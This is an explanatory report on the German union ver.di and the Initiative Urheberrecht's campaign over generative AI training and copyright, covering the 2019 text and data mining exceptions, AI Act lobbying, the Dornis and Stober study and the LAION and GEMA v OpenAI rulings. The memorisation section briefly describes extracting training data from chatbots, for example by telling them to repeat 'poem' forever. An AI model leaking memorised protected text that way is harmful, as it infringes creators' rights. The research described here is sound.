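# ver.di and the Initiative Urheberrecht on generative AI and creators' copyright

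## The union, the alliance and the copyright rules in dispute

The Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, or ver.di, is Germany's united services union. Most of its members work in areas such as public administration, health care, retail and transport, but it also organises writers, journalists, musicians, actors, film crews and visual artists. It belongs to the Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative), an alliance of more than 40 creators' associations and unions that lobbies on copyright in Berlin and Brussels.

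Since 2023 the union and the alliance have campaigned on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing works. They want AI companies to ask permission before training on protected works, pay for the use and disclose which works they used. AI companies usually reply that European law already permits the copying. They cite a 2019 exception that allows "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material, without permission or payment.

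### What ver.di's creative members live on

Writers in ver.di belong to the VS (the German writers' association), literary translators to the VdÜ, and journalists to the dju. Other groups cover broadcasting and film, music, the performing arts and the visual arts. In a statement to the Justice Ministry, ver.di (2020) said these groups had about 45,000 members in total and called itself the largest association of professional creatives in Germany.

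Under German law, authors cannot sell their copyright itself. They grant rights to use a work, and can keep earning from it as long as they have further rights to grant. A newspaper, for example, pays to print an article once, and a second newspaper that wants it pays again. If the first buyer takes all the rights, the author has none left to sell. In Initiative Urheberrecht's anniversary magazine, *25 Jahre IU* (2025), the screenwriter Pim G. Richter describes how this happened in television. The public broadcasters ARD and ZDF paid modest fees for repeats, while the new private channels offered much more for a script but took all the rights and paid nothing afterwards. ver.di has fought these "total buy-out" contracts for years because they deprive authors of income from further uses of their work.

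Creators earn little from their work. Lisa Mangold, who heads ver.di's arts and culture section, told the Bundestag's culture committee in *Soziale Lage von Künstlerinnen und Künstlern* (2026) that self-employed creative or journalistic work brings in an average of 21,016 euros a year. The figure comes from the Künstlersozialkasse, the social insurance fund for freelance artists and journalists. People who work with words earn the most, with women averaging 22,031 euros and men 27,670. Women in music average 13,859. Across all the arts, women earn a quarter less than men. In a 2024 ver.di survey of authors, only 5.7% could live entirely on what they earned as authors, and another 11.3% could live mainly on it.

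The insurance figures are members' own forecasts for the coming year, and members have a reason to guess low because their contributions rise with the forecast. The figures also do not separate licence fees from other freelance income, and Mangold names public arts funding as the largest source of income for artists. They are therefore good evidence that freelancers have little to fall back on, but weak evidence of how much they depend on copyright. That dependence is probably much greater for a novelist or a composer than for a dancer in a subsidised company.

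### A campaign for better contracts

The alliance is older than ver.di. It began in spring 2000, when six organisations founded an "initiative for the reform of authors' contract law", the rules on what authors can demand from the publishers, broadcasters and producers who use their work. The Justice Ministry had announced proposals based on a draft by a group of law professors. Benno Pöppelmann, then legal counsel of the German Journalists' Association (DJV), expected the companies to unite in rejecting them and suggested that the creators' side should act together too.

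ver.di came into being only in 2001, through a merger of five unions. Two of those five, the media union IG Medien and the white-collar union DAG, were among the alliance's six founders, so ver.di inherited a founder's place. The first push, though, came from Pöppelmann's DJV, which competes with ver.di's dju for journalists. The other founders were the associations of visual artists, screenwriters and theatre publishers. The last of these sits a little oddly with Pöppelmann's memory of an alliance of groups that represented authors' interests alone.

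The law the campaign had sought took effect on 1 July 2002. Frank Werneke explained how it was meant to work in ver.di's statement to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Enquete-Kommission "Kultur in Deutschland"* (2004). Parliament gave authors a claim to fair pay but set no rates. Associations of creators and of companies were to negotiate "joint remuneration rules" for each branch. Authors could also reopen a contract if their fee was far out of proportion to what the work earned, and they no longer had to show that its success was unexpected.

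ver.di had difficulty getting the companies to negotiate. It sent its proposals for authors and translators to the book trade association on the day the law took effect, but the association replied that it had no mandate. Publishers then formed special bodies for the talks, and the talks on translators' pay failed. When ver.di called for arbitration, the bodies declared that they had dissolved. By 2010 only fiction authors and freelance newspaper journalists were covered by agreed rules.

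In 2025, Pöppelmann said the alliance had partly met his hopes. He considered the reforms of 2002 and 2017 a good legal basis, but said that companies still resist fair pay and that creators often lack the will to enforce their claims. He blamed the worst defeats on unions and associations that pursue their own members' interests in negotiations instead of working together. This history matters to the AI dispute because a legal claim to fair pay had already proved of little use where nobody could make companies bargain.

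The campaign took its present name in October 2003 and widened its focus to copyright as a whole. From 2015 to 2019 it lobbied for the EU's directive on copyright in the digital single market, mostly with online platforms in mind. Its chair, the film composer Micki Meuser, calls the directive's adoption and transposition into German law the alliance's greatest success. The same directive contains the text and data mining exceptions that AI companies now invoke.

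### The alliance today

The alliance says it speaks for about 140,000 authors and performers. It has no individual members, so the number is a total across its member organisations. If that total includes all of ver.di's 45,000 creatives, the union accounts for roughly a third.

The number of member organisations varies with the source:

| Date | Members | Where the alliance gives the number |
|---|---|---|
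| Spring 2000 | 6 | Anniversary magazine |
| 2012 | more than 30 | Anniversary magazine |
| 26 April 2023 | 44 | Parliament's lobby register |
| 16 June 2023 | 42 | Anniversary magazine, on a rally in Berlin |
| 9 December 2024 | 44 | Parliament's lobby register |
| October 2025 | more than 40 | Statement on a draft AI law |

The April 2023 member count comes from Deutscher Bundestag (2023) and the latest one from Initiative Urheberrecht (2025). The Initiative Urheberrecht's English website gives both 42 and 44 on one undated page. The counts seem more likely to vary because of loose counting than because two members left and returned during 2023.

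The alliance is a registered association in Bonn with an office in Berlin, and its members elect a board every three years. Its lobby register entry of March 2026, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists Meuser as chair, ver.di's Lisa Mangold as deputy chair and the director Jobst Oetzmann as treasurer. Mangold was already deputy chair in September 2023. The alliance's website still shows an older board with Richter, Meuser and Valentin Döring. Döring, whom the anniversary magazine describes as ver.di's legal counsel, is no longer on the board.

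Katharina Uppenbrink has run the office as managing director since 2014. The composer Matthias Hornschuh has been the creators' spokesperson since 2021, when he succeeded Gerhard Pfennig, a lawyer who had earlier helped run the collecting society for visual artists. Hornschuh and Meuser both sit on the supervisory board of GEMA, the collecting society for music, which is relevant because the alliance proposes payment schemes that collecting societies would administer.

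Members meet regularly to agree on a common position. Their most visible event is an annual copyright conference, which grew out of a first congress in September 2013 and brings together creators, legal scholars and politicians. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig spoke there in 2025.

Membership fees are the alliance's largest source of income, followed by public grants. Since 2020 Initiative Musik, a federal funding body, has increasingly supported the alliance's projects, especially its communications, with money from the Federal Government Commissioner for Culture and the Media. The alliance therefore lobbies a government that helps fund its public relations, though the amounts appear modest from the register. For 2025 it declared lobbying costs of between 20,001 and 30,000 euros and a quarter of a full-time post. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so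 these figures exclude its work in Brussels.

### ver.di's position before generative AI

ver.di set out its general view of digital copyright in October 2010, when the argument was about file sharing. In ver.di's *Internet und Digitalisierung* the union welcomed easier access to culture but denied that free access had to mean access free of charge. It respected artists who chose to give work away under open licences. It would not make unpaid work a guide for union policy.

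The popular reform idea of the time was the "culture flat rate", a charge on every internet user, like the broadcasting fee, that would have made all private copying legal. ver.di rejected it because it would have taken away authors' right to decide whether, when and how to publish a work, and would have made the general public pay for some people's infringements. For enforcement, the union preferred education and on-screen warnings. It would accept moderate fines if a judge ordered them, but ruled out data retention and cutting people off from the internet.

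In a second paper, published in September 2012, ver.di's federal executive now called for prosecution of infringers, liability for providers and a separate right for press publishers. It rejected the culture flat rate again, as well as US-style fair use and open access. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Respekt für geistige Leistung und künstlerische Arbeit* (2012) took the same side that autumn, placing the slogan "pay instead of control" under a heading about the attack on copyright. Both organisations had therefore refused to give up creators' right to grant permission in return for payment ten years before they had to take a position on AI.

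### Copies, exceptions and payment

The exclusive right at issue here, one of several that copyright gives authors, is the reproduction right: only the author may copy a work or permit others to copy it. A file on a server is a copy, just as a printed book is, even if no human ever opens it. The *Positionspapier zum Urheberrecht* from VG WORT, the collecting society for writers, states that, by default, nobody may use a work without the author's consent unless the law expressly allows it.

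German law allows many uses of copyrighted works without permission but often requires payment for them. Consumers may make private copies, for example, and in return manufacturers of printers, USB sticks and other copying devices pay a levy, and copy shops also pay. Individual creators could not collect this money themselves, so collecting societies do it: GEMA for music, VG Wort for texts and VG Bild-Kunst for images. The societies hold rights in trust under the supervision of the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. They record or estimate which works people use, charge for the use and distribute the income by a formula that their governing bodies set. Some also pay publishers, and ver.di supported a 2020 government proposal to guarantee authors at least two thirds of this shared income.

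The two text and data mining exceptions in the 2019 directive, which Germany transposed in 2021, carry no such price. Both cover only works to which the user has lawful access, which leaves out pirated copies. They differ in whom they serve:

| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 3 of the directive, section 60d of the German Copyright Act | Article 4 of the directive, section 44b of the German Copyright Act |
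| Who may copy | Mainly research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Can the rights holder refuse? | No | Yes, by reserving the right |
| Payment | None | None |

The EU legislators explained the last line in the directive's recitals. They expected research copying to do rights holders only minimal harm, so they told member states not to provide compensation. That reasoning fits a university that counts word frequencies in old newspapers much better than it fits a company that sells machine-written articles, yet the recital extends the ban on compensation to both exceptions.

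ver.di raised this early. The German draft of January 2020 defined text and data mining as automated analysis of works to gain information, in particular about "patterns, trends and correlations". The union objected that the drafters had overlooked machines that write, translate and compose. Once a system analyses word choice and style in order to imitate them, ver.di argued, the law should treat it differently from analysis for information alone. It found it macabre to ask authors for free training material for machines meant to replace them. ChatGPT was almost three years away. Parliament passed the exception without payment all the same, and whether AI training falls under it at all is now the central legal dispute; the alliance holds that it does not.

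If it does, creators can only opt out. The general exception lets anyone copy a work until the rights holder reserves the right, and for works online the reservation must be machine-readable, so that a program collecting text can detect it. The creator has to arrange this and may not be able to. A freelance journalist whose article is on a newspaper's website does not control the site's code, and a novelist has no say over a web page that quotes three chapters.

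Authors who opt out also cannot find out whether it worked. The Netzwerk Autorenrechte, which represents 15 associations with 16,500 authors and translators in the German-speaking countries, complains that nobody who collects or uses training data confirms having seen a reservation, and that developers refuse to name the titles they used. Mangold told the Bundestag in April 2026 that the opt-out so far exists only on paper.

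## The appeals of 2023 during the AI Act negotiations

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the 2019 directive was already law, but the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, a regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for the companies that sell them. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for generative AI. In spring 2023 the act was about to enter the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, the member states and the Commission agree on a final text. The alliance wanted that text to include rules on training data.

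### The letter of 19 April 2023

The alliance wrote to all three institutions on 19 April. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023) puts the number of signatories at 43 guilds and unions. Reuters counted 42 in a report published by Fox Business as *German authors, performers call for tougher ChatGPT rules amid copyright concerns*, and named ver.di and the trade union confederation DGB among them. ver.di has no chapter of its own in the call's long section where individual professions describe their situation. The rival DJV wrote the chapter on journalism, though ver.di's literary translators contributed to another.

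Much of the argument came from Thomas Höppner, a law professor and partner at the law firm Hausfeld, whom the letter lists as legal counsel. A press release, Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI?* (2023), credits him with a substantial part in it. In the alliance's June magazine, Initiative Urheberrecht's *IU Mag #7 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Matthias Hornschuh quotes a passage as Höppner's own. Höppner works on competition law as well as intellectual property, and by his own account had spent more than ten years fighting search engines and platforms on behalf of content companies. Several of the demands concern competition policy more than copyright.

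The signatories wanted Europe to admit a foundation model, a large model on which other developers build applications, only if its provider met certain conditions. The provider would have to disclose all training material, show a legal basis for collecting and using it, and document that an adequate share came from European and from professional sources. The provider would be liable for everything the model generated, and could not promote AI content over human work or also run a search engine or a social network. A growing share of the computing that produces the model's answers would have to take place in Europe.

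The ban on running platforms was the most radical of these. The signatories reasoned that a company with both a search engine and a text generator would rather show users its own cheap output than send them to works that cost a licence fee. The ban would have forced Google, Microsoft and Meta to choose between selling their models in Europe and keeping their platforms.

On copyright the letter is more exact. A provider should have to prove:

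1. how it collected its training data;
2. how it checked whether a source had reserved its rights against text and data mining;
3. that it used none of the reserved data;
4. that it did not obtain such data from third parties, including research organisations;
5. that it paid all rights holders whose protected works it used without consent.

The fourth proof was meant to stop companies from obtaining reserved works through research organisations, whose copying rights holders cannot refuse. The signatories pointed to Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the web for researchers and whose data OpenAI used, and to Stability AI's cooperation with the University of Munich. The first four proofs would mostly have enforced the directive as it stood. The fifth would have gone further, at least if AI training falls under the general exception, which requires no payment.

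### Safety, and who should answer for it

A large part of the letter has little to do with copyright. The signatories shared the fear, "increasingly expressed even by AI experts", of losing control over such systems. They quoted the twelve risks OpenAI had listed in its report on GPT-4, which range from "hallucinations" (falsehoods presented as fact) to the spread of weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". They also cited a warning from Europol about criminal use. They linked these risks to their own cause by arguing that output depends on input, so anyone who wants reliable answers has to know what went into the model. They also did not want their members' work to serve as raw material for disinformation. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, which probably explains why a copyright alliance led with safety.

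OpenAI's list is good evidence that the company knew of the risks. The letter's other evidence is weaker. To support the claim that risks grow with the size of a model, the signatories cited slides by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun argued that if each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of leading away from any correct answer, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. But this argument concerns the length of answers, not the size of models, and it assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. If it were true, better training data would not have solved the problem either.

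The signatories had a stronger argument about who should bear the duties. OpenAI had recommended that developers who build on its models give their users documentation and guidance, which the alliance saw as an attempt to pass on responsibility. A small firm that adapts GPT-4 for translation cannot inspect the training data, let alone repair it, whereas the model's maker can set conditions for access, as app stores do. The maker should therefore bear most of the duties, and the smaller firm should answer only for its own changes.

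The German government disagreed. In an answer printed by the Bundestag, it held that regulation should stay focused on applications, because a general model can serve many purposes and its risks arise only when it is used. This is reasonable for safety, since a chatbot that gives medical advice needs different precautions from one that writes poems. It does not work for copyright, because the copying is finished before anyone builds an application.

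### Does a model learn as a person does?

Defenders of AI training often compare it to a person taking inspiration from books or pictures, which needs nobody's permission. Initiative Urheberrecht gave several replies of uneven quality in the April letter.

The signatories wrote that the great art and music schools do not train their students on stolen works. This assumes that the copying is unlawful, which is the point in dispute. The argument does count against companies that trained on pirated books, which happened according to the letter's chapter on literature. The signatories also objected that models do not understand what they are doing, but under copyright law it has never mattered whether a copier understands the work.

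Another reply was that generative AI takes works apart and recombines the digital pieces in a form that hides the source. The alliance itself gave a different account five months later. Initiative Urheberrecht's position paper *Generative KI* (September 2023) explains that training produces a model that predicts probable sequences of words or pixels, and that the model no longer contains the works as copies in the "classic" sense. It still considers it probable that a model contains copies in the legal sense, because ChatGPT can reproduce poems and other protected texts. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal analysis from May 2023, accepts that models can reproduce training works but calls such cases rare.

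The alliance's best reply concerns why the law leaves human learning free. A person takes years to master a craft and then becomes another author who adds new works to the culture, whereas a model produces substitutes for its sources in record time without becoming an author. One can object that human students also compete with their teachers, and that people use models to make new works, as the musicians in the letter say they do. There is still a difference of scale, because no single student can displace a whole profession. That is a serious reason to treat human and machine learning differently, but it is an argument about what the law should be.

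The April letter leaves out a simpler difference between human learning and AI training. Someone who reads a book makes no copy of it, while a company that trains a model first copies the book to a server. The September paper starts from this copying, which it says no side disputes. A student who scanned a whole library to study it would also need permission or a legal exception. The comparison with human learning therefore cannot show that training needs neither, and is at most a reason for having an exception.

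### From the Brandenburg Gate to the January letter

Eight days after the letter, members of the European Parliament agreed that companies offering generative AI must disclose the copyrighted material they used. Mukherjee and Foo (2023) reported in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, citing a source familiar with the talks, that some committee members had first proposed banning training on copyrighted works altogether but gave that up in favour of disclosure.

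Katharina Uppenbrink wrote in the June magazine that the alliance's work had partly influenced European policy, and Uppenbrink and Hornschuh (2023), in *Mitgliederinformationen_17_23 EXTRA*, told members that the new drafts already contained some of its proposals. The timing is consistent with such influence but is weak evidence of it. The April letter comments on a draft article about general-purpose AI dated 16 March, so Parliament had begun work on such models before the letter went out. Wolters Kluwer traced the disclosure duty to growing calls for transparency and gave the letter as one example. Another was a recommendation from Communia, which defends the opt-out that the alliance rejects.

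The early draft required only "a summary" of copyrighted training data. On 11 May the committees agreed on "a sufficiently detailed summary", according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Parliament adopted that wording on 14 June.

Two days later the alliance demonstrated at the Brandenburg Gate under the motto "AI? Act now". It chose the date because Bitkom, the digital industry's association, and others had declared it "Digital Day". Journalists, photographers, musicians, actors and illustrators took part, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Demo vor Brandenburger Tor* (2023), which gives no attendance figure. The speakers repeated the April demands, and the alliance still considered the amended draft far too weak.

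In September, Initiative Urheberrecht published replacement text for the Act, *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023), together with the position paper. Under this text, providers would publish a complete and current list of the content they had used instead of the summary, with the exact web address of each item and, where necessary, the publisher's name. They would need express permission before using any protected work, and would owe fair payment that rights holders could not waive. Any use of a work published in the EU would count as a use within the EU, wherever the servers were. All AI output would carry a visible label, except where a person had only used AI to edit their own work.

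Wolters Kluwer had already called an itemised list of copyrighted works impossible. Copyright arises without registration, even quite modest works qualify, and data on who owns them are poor. The September wording avoids much of this problem because providers would list all content, without having to work out which items are protected or who owns them. The list would not help everyone, because an illustrator would still have to find every website that had shown a particular picture, and a scanned book may have no web address at all.

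As a fallback from its position on consent, the alliance also asked for a workable opt-out and a duty to pay in case the courts applied the text and data mining exceptions to training after all. Neither September text still included the ban on running platforms or the minimum of European computing.

In November, Germany, France and Italy endangered the disclosure duty by circulating an informal paper against binding rules for foundation models. According to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Die Politik von heute ist die Zukunft Europas* (2023), the three governments wanted to regulate only applications and would have required no disclosure of what the models contained. In SPIO's *Rechteinhaber Positionierung AI Act Transparenzregelungen* (2023), rights holders had already asked the German government to tighten the duty so that they could identify every protected work. On 27 November, during its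 annual conference, the alliance sent the government a joint protest with collecting societies and associations from the press, publishing, film and music industries.

The public showed less interest. Netzwerk Autorenrechte's petition against the three governments' position, *European cultural communities call for human-centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* (2023), had 4,265 of its target of 50,000 supporters three days before it closed.

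The novelist Nina George (2023) recorded in *Die richtige Konferenz zum richtigen Zeitpunkt* that officials at the conference were divided. The representative of the federal culture commissioner called transparency about training data decisive. The Justice Ministry's representative wanted to revisit text and data mining but warned that disclosure had to be feasible and reasonable. A Commission official answered that creators already had a remedy, the opt-out.

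In the December negotiations, the three governments pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. No source connects this outcome to the alliance's protest.

Member states still had to approve the deal on 2 February 2024. A week before, the alliance published an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four members of the government. The letter, Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), called the compromise the absolute minimum of protection and asked Germany to vote for it. ver.di and its journalists' and writers' groups signed, as did newspaper publishers, private broadcasters and the record industry, the kind of companies from which ver.di has long tried to win better contracts. The signatories agreed on transparency and licensing, but not necessarily on who should get the money. The September paper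 had warned that payments to rights holders do not always reach authors.

### What reached the final Act

According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the member states approved the text and Parliament followed on 13 March 2024. By then, the term "general-purpose AI models" had replaced "foundation models". Two provisions of Article 53 deal with copyright. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)). They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training (Article 53(1)(d)).

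| The alliance's demand | In the final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the model's maker | Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models | Met |
| Complete list of training material | Public summary of training content | Diluted |
| Proof of a legal basis and of respect for opt-outs | Copyright policy | Diluted |
| Visible label on all AI output | Machine-readable marking; visible labels for deepfakes and some texts | Diluted |
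| Permission before training | Nothing beyond existing copyright law | Dropped |
| Payment for training | Nothing | Dropped |
| Liability of the provider for all output | Nothing | Dropped |
| Separation from platforms, European computing, shares of European and professional sources | Nothing | Dropped |

The summary now covers all training content, while Parliament's version covered only copyrighted data. This matches the alliance's September wording, though it also resolves the objection that nobody can sort protected from unprotected works. The gain is limited because, under the Act's recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections. A novelist might learn that a company used a certain collection of books, but not whether it included a particular novel.

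Parliament's June text did not include the copyright policy, so it must have been added during the trilogue. It resembles the second and third proofs in the April letter, except that a provider has to adopt a policy and need not prove anything before selling the model. The policy is also awkward for the alliance, because a duty to respect opt-outs makes sense only if the text and data mining exception can cover AI training. The alliance denies that it can, and AI companies can now cite the Act in support of their reading.

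## Is training copying, and is it text and data mining? The Dornis and Stober study

In spring 2024, while the AI Act was being adopted, the alliance commissioned a study to support its view that the text and data mining exceptions do not cover AI training. It chose Tim W. Dornis, a professor of private and intellectual property law in Hanover, and Sebastian Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg. They presented the results in the European Parliament on 5 September 2024 and published them as an open-access book, *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (Dornis and Stober, 2024). They conclude that developers of generative AI copy protected works at several stages, and that no exception of practical importance covers this copying.

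Stober wrote the technical chapter and Dornis the legal ones. The book names the alliance as the client and describes its contents as the authors' own views. In 2025 the two repeated that the alliance had paid and that the views were theirs. The alliance probably did not want the opposite conclusion, so the study is best read as the strongest case for one side. Malte Stieper, a law professor in Halle, presents much of the case for the other side. His paper *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI* draws on an opinion written for the German Library Association, which also has an interest in the answer because researchers want to train models on library collections.

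### From a website to an answer

The lyrics of a well-known song pass through five steps on their way into a chatbot's answer:

| Step | What happens to the lyrics | What the study finds |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A program downloads a web page with the lyrics | A copy |
| Preparation | The developer cleans the text and stores it in a training corpus | A copy |
| Training | The model's parameters change so that it predicts the lyrics better | A copy inside the model |
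| Release | The company offers a chatbot or lets people download the model | Making available to the public whatever the model contains |
| Output | A user asks for the song and the chatbot prints some or all of it | A copy or an adaptation, depending on the answer |

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. Stieper also treats storing training texts as copying that needs consent or an exception. In September 2024, in the first German ruling on AI training data, the Hamburg Regional Court also held that LAION had made a reproduction when it downloaded one of Robert Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, had compiled a dataset of almost six billion links to images with their descriptions, and it downloaded the photograph to check whether the description fitted. The court still dismissed the photographer's claim, as the law firm REVERA reports, because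 LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research.

Developers might invoke the older exception for temporary copies. It covers a copy that is transient or incidental, forms an essential part of a technical process, serves a lawful use and has no economic significance of its own. Dornis and Stober find that a training corpus does not qualify. The law professor Franz Hofmann agrees, although he thinks training should be lawful and free of charge. In a Berlin talk summarised by Suilmann (2024) in *Generative KI im Spiegel des Urheberrechts*, he said that the exception requires a fleeting copy, whereas a corpus is permanent. The Hamburg court also rejected the exception for LAION's download. The brief copies made in a computer's working memory during training are more likely to qualify, but that would not help a developer who also needs a legal basis for copying works into the corpus.

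### Copies inside the model

It is much harder to say whether the trained model contains a copy. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the lyrics, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct one more probable. This process does not save the text as such.

Models nevertheless retain some of their training data. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, distinguish memorisation, the storage of particular training examples in the parameters, from regurgitation, their near-verbatim reproduction in the output. Regurgitation proves memorisation unless the user supplied the text. Suppose a model has learned only how pop songs usually go, and gives each correct next word of a lyric a probability of one in ten. It would produce thirty correct words in a row with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which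 rules out luck. The absence of regurgitation is much weaker evidence that a model has not memorised a text, because the model can need a particular prompt to reproduce it. When researchers told some chatbots to repeat the word "poem" forever, the chatbots eventually stopped and printed fragments of their training data instead.

Stober and Dornis summarise an experiment in which researchers prompted language models with excerpts from their training data. Larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones from the same family. Texts that occurred more often in the data were easier to extract, and longer excerpts in the prompt made extraction easier by orders of magnitude. Image models show similar effects. One of them reproduced a particular sofa from its training data when prompts included the phrase "canvas wall art print".

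This matters for the alliance because famous works are repeated more often. Hundreds of websites print the words of a hit song, so a large model may well memorise them. A poem that appeared once in a small magazine is much less likely to leave a recoverable copy, although its author lost just as much control over it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that current models contain copies of some works, usually in part, but it does not show that they contain every work used in training.

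The study also argues that training represents the contents of works in the model's vector space, the system of numerical coordinates it uses to relate words to each other, and that this representation is itself a reproduction. By that reasoning, even the obscure poem would be reproduced. But it is hard to call a set of coordinates a copy of a poem if nobody can recover the poem from it. The 2025 article is more careful. It cites research in which different measures of memorisation gave conflicting results, and accepts that not every learned pattern is an infringing copy.

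Hofmann objected in Berlin that even a work stored in a model would not be a copy in the legal sense, because people cannot perceive it directly. According to the study, however, the law does not require direct perception. This seems right, since nobody can read a file on a hard disk without a machine either. The AI researcher Jakob Uszkoreit raised a more serious, technical objection at the same conference. He said it was unclear how models store information and doubted that anyone would find out. He added that it is much harder to show that something is absent from a model than to show that it is present. This uncertainty hurts creators whose works never appear in an output, because they would have to prove that the model contains those works.

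The collecting society GEMA avoided this problem by choosing songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could output. It sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular training texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction, even if the lyrics existed in them only as probability values, since it was enough that people could perceive the lyrics with technical help. The court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

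This is the study's greatest success in court so far, but it may not last as models change. Stober and Dornis list several ways to reduce memorisation, such as removing duplicates from the training data. Other measures only block certain prompts. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, mainly from American law, that filtering outputs cannot cure an infringement because the copy remains in the parameters. A developer who prevented memorisation during training would leave no copy in the model, and so would have an answer to the Munich ruling despite having trained on every song.

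### Does training count as text and data mining?

The alliance therefore needs the study's other main argument, that developers cannot rely on the text and data mining exceptions even for the copies they make while gathering data. If this is correct, developers need permission for the obscure poem too.

The argument starts from the basic rule that copyright protects the form an author gives to a text but not the facts and ideas in it. Dornis calls the content of a text its semantic information and the form, including the choice and order of words, its syntactic information. On this view, text and data mining uses only the semantic information. Someone who searches thousands of articles for reports of a drug's side effects wants the facts. A developer of generative AI also needs the phrasing, because the model is supposed to write.

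Stieper answers that the law contains no such limit. Its definition of text and data mining expressly includes information about patterns, and the patterns in a text are mostly syntactic. Literary scholars, for example, analyse sentence structure to find out who wrote an anonymous book, which everyone accepts as text mining. Stieper also cites a review in which Michael Denga, his co-author on an earlier article, called the study's distinction an untenable assumption.

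Stober and Dornis partly concede this point in their 2025 article. They accept that some text and data mining analyses expression, including style, but say that its aim is typically analytical rather than generative. Purpose is a better basis for the distinction, and close to the one ver.di used in 2020. But if analysing protected expression can be text and data mining, the use of expression alone no longer sets training apart, and the argument depends entirely on what the developer wants the analysis for.

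On the wording, the study argues that training does not produce information for anyone to read. The patterns stay in the model, which uses them to generate new content. Stieper considers this the only difficult point, because the German definition refers to gaining information "from" works. The directive is broader and covers any automated technique for analysing text and data "in order to generate information". German courts have to interpret their statute in line with the directive, and Stieper thinks that a model's answers can count as such information. His view is convincing when a chatbot explains how newspapers of the 1920s reported on strikes, but less so when it writes a love song.

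Dornis and Stober also argue from the purpose and history of the exception. They say that the EU legislators of 2019 were thinking of extracting information and did not foresee machines that produce creative work, and in one heading they call the directive a relic of the AI Stone Age. Stieper replies that courts interpret a law by its objective purpose under present conditions. According to its recitals, the directive is meant to encourage innovation in the private sector and "new applications or technologies", and the official explanation of the German statute mentions machine learning as a use of the exception. Dornis and Stober also give objective purpose priority over what the legislators had in mind, which weakens their own historical argument. That argument is even weaker for Germany, because ver.di had warned the ministry about machines that write and compose before Parliament adopted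 the exception.

The AI Act gives Stieper another argument. Its recitals mention the text and data mining exceptions in connection with training large generative models, and Article 53 includes a duty to respect opt-outs. Dornis and Stober respond that the Act's legislators never examined how training differs from text and data mining. A later law on product safety does not settle what the directive meant in 2019. Still, Article 53 is easier to explain on Stieper's reading than on theirs.

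According to Stieper, most German legal scholars who have written on the question agree with him, as does the federal government. He lists more than a dozen authors or teams on his side and five who reject or doubt his view. His count shows that the alliance relies on a minority opinion, though it proves little about the law.

Dornis and Stober also argue that even if the exceptions cover training, it fails the three-step test in international and European copyright law. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. In their view, training fails the second step because generative AI competes with the works it learned from. They report that a US judge, Vince Chhabria, took a similar concern seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025. He accepted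 that a model able to produce millions of competing works could harm the market for the originals, and, by their account, rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching children to write. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence of harm. A creator who used the three-step test in Europe would probably need such evidence too.

Stober and Dornis acknowledge that if training is not text and data mining, researchers also lose the protection of the exceptions, and they advise researchers to obtain permission before using protected works. A university that wants to build a model for medieval German would face the same problem as OpenAI but have much less money for licences.

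### The courts on the exception

No court has accepted the study's main argument about text and data mining, and its best result so far is that one court left the question open. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Hamburg Regional Court did not need to decide whether a company could have relied on the general exception, but Stieper counts it among the courts that regard AI training as text and data mining. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that both exceptions allowed LAION's download. The agency's website had forbidden automated use in ordinary English, which the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The court expressly left open whether the later training of a model is text and data mining, and it allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

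The Munich court was less favourable in *GEMA v OpenAI*, accepting that the exception can cover the copies developers make when assembling a training corpus. But it refused to extend the exception to the memorised lyrics, because storing a whole song in the model is not necessary for analysing it. GEMA therefore won without needing the argument that the alliance had made for all works. Stieper's reading of the exception is consistent with this result, since it allows developers to extract information only if they do not reproduce a text's protected structure.

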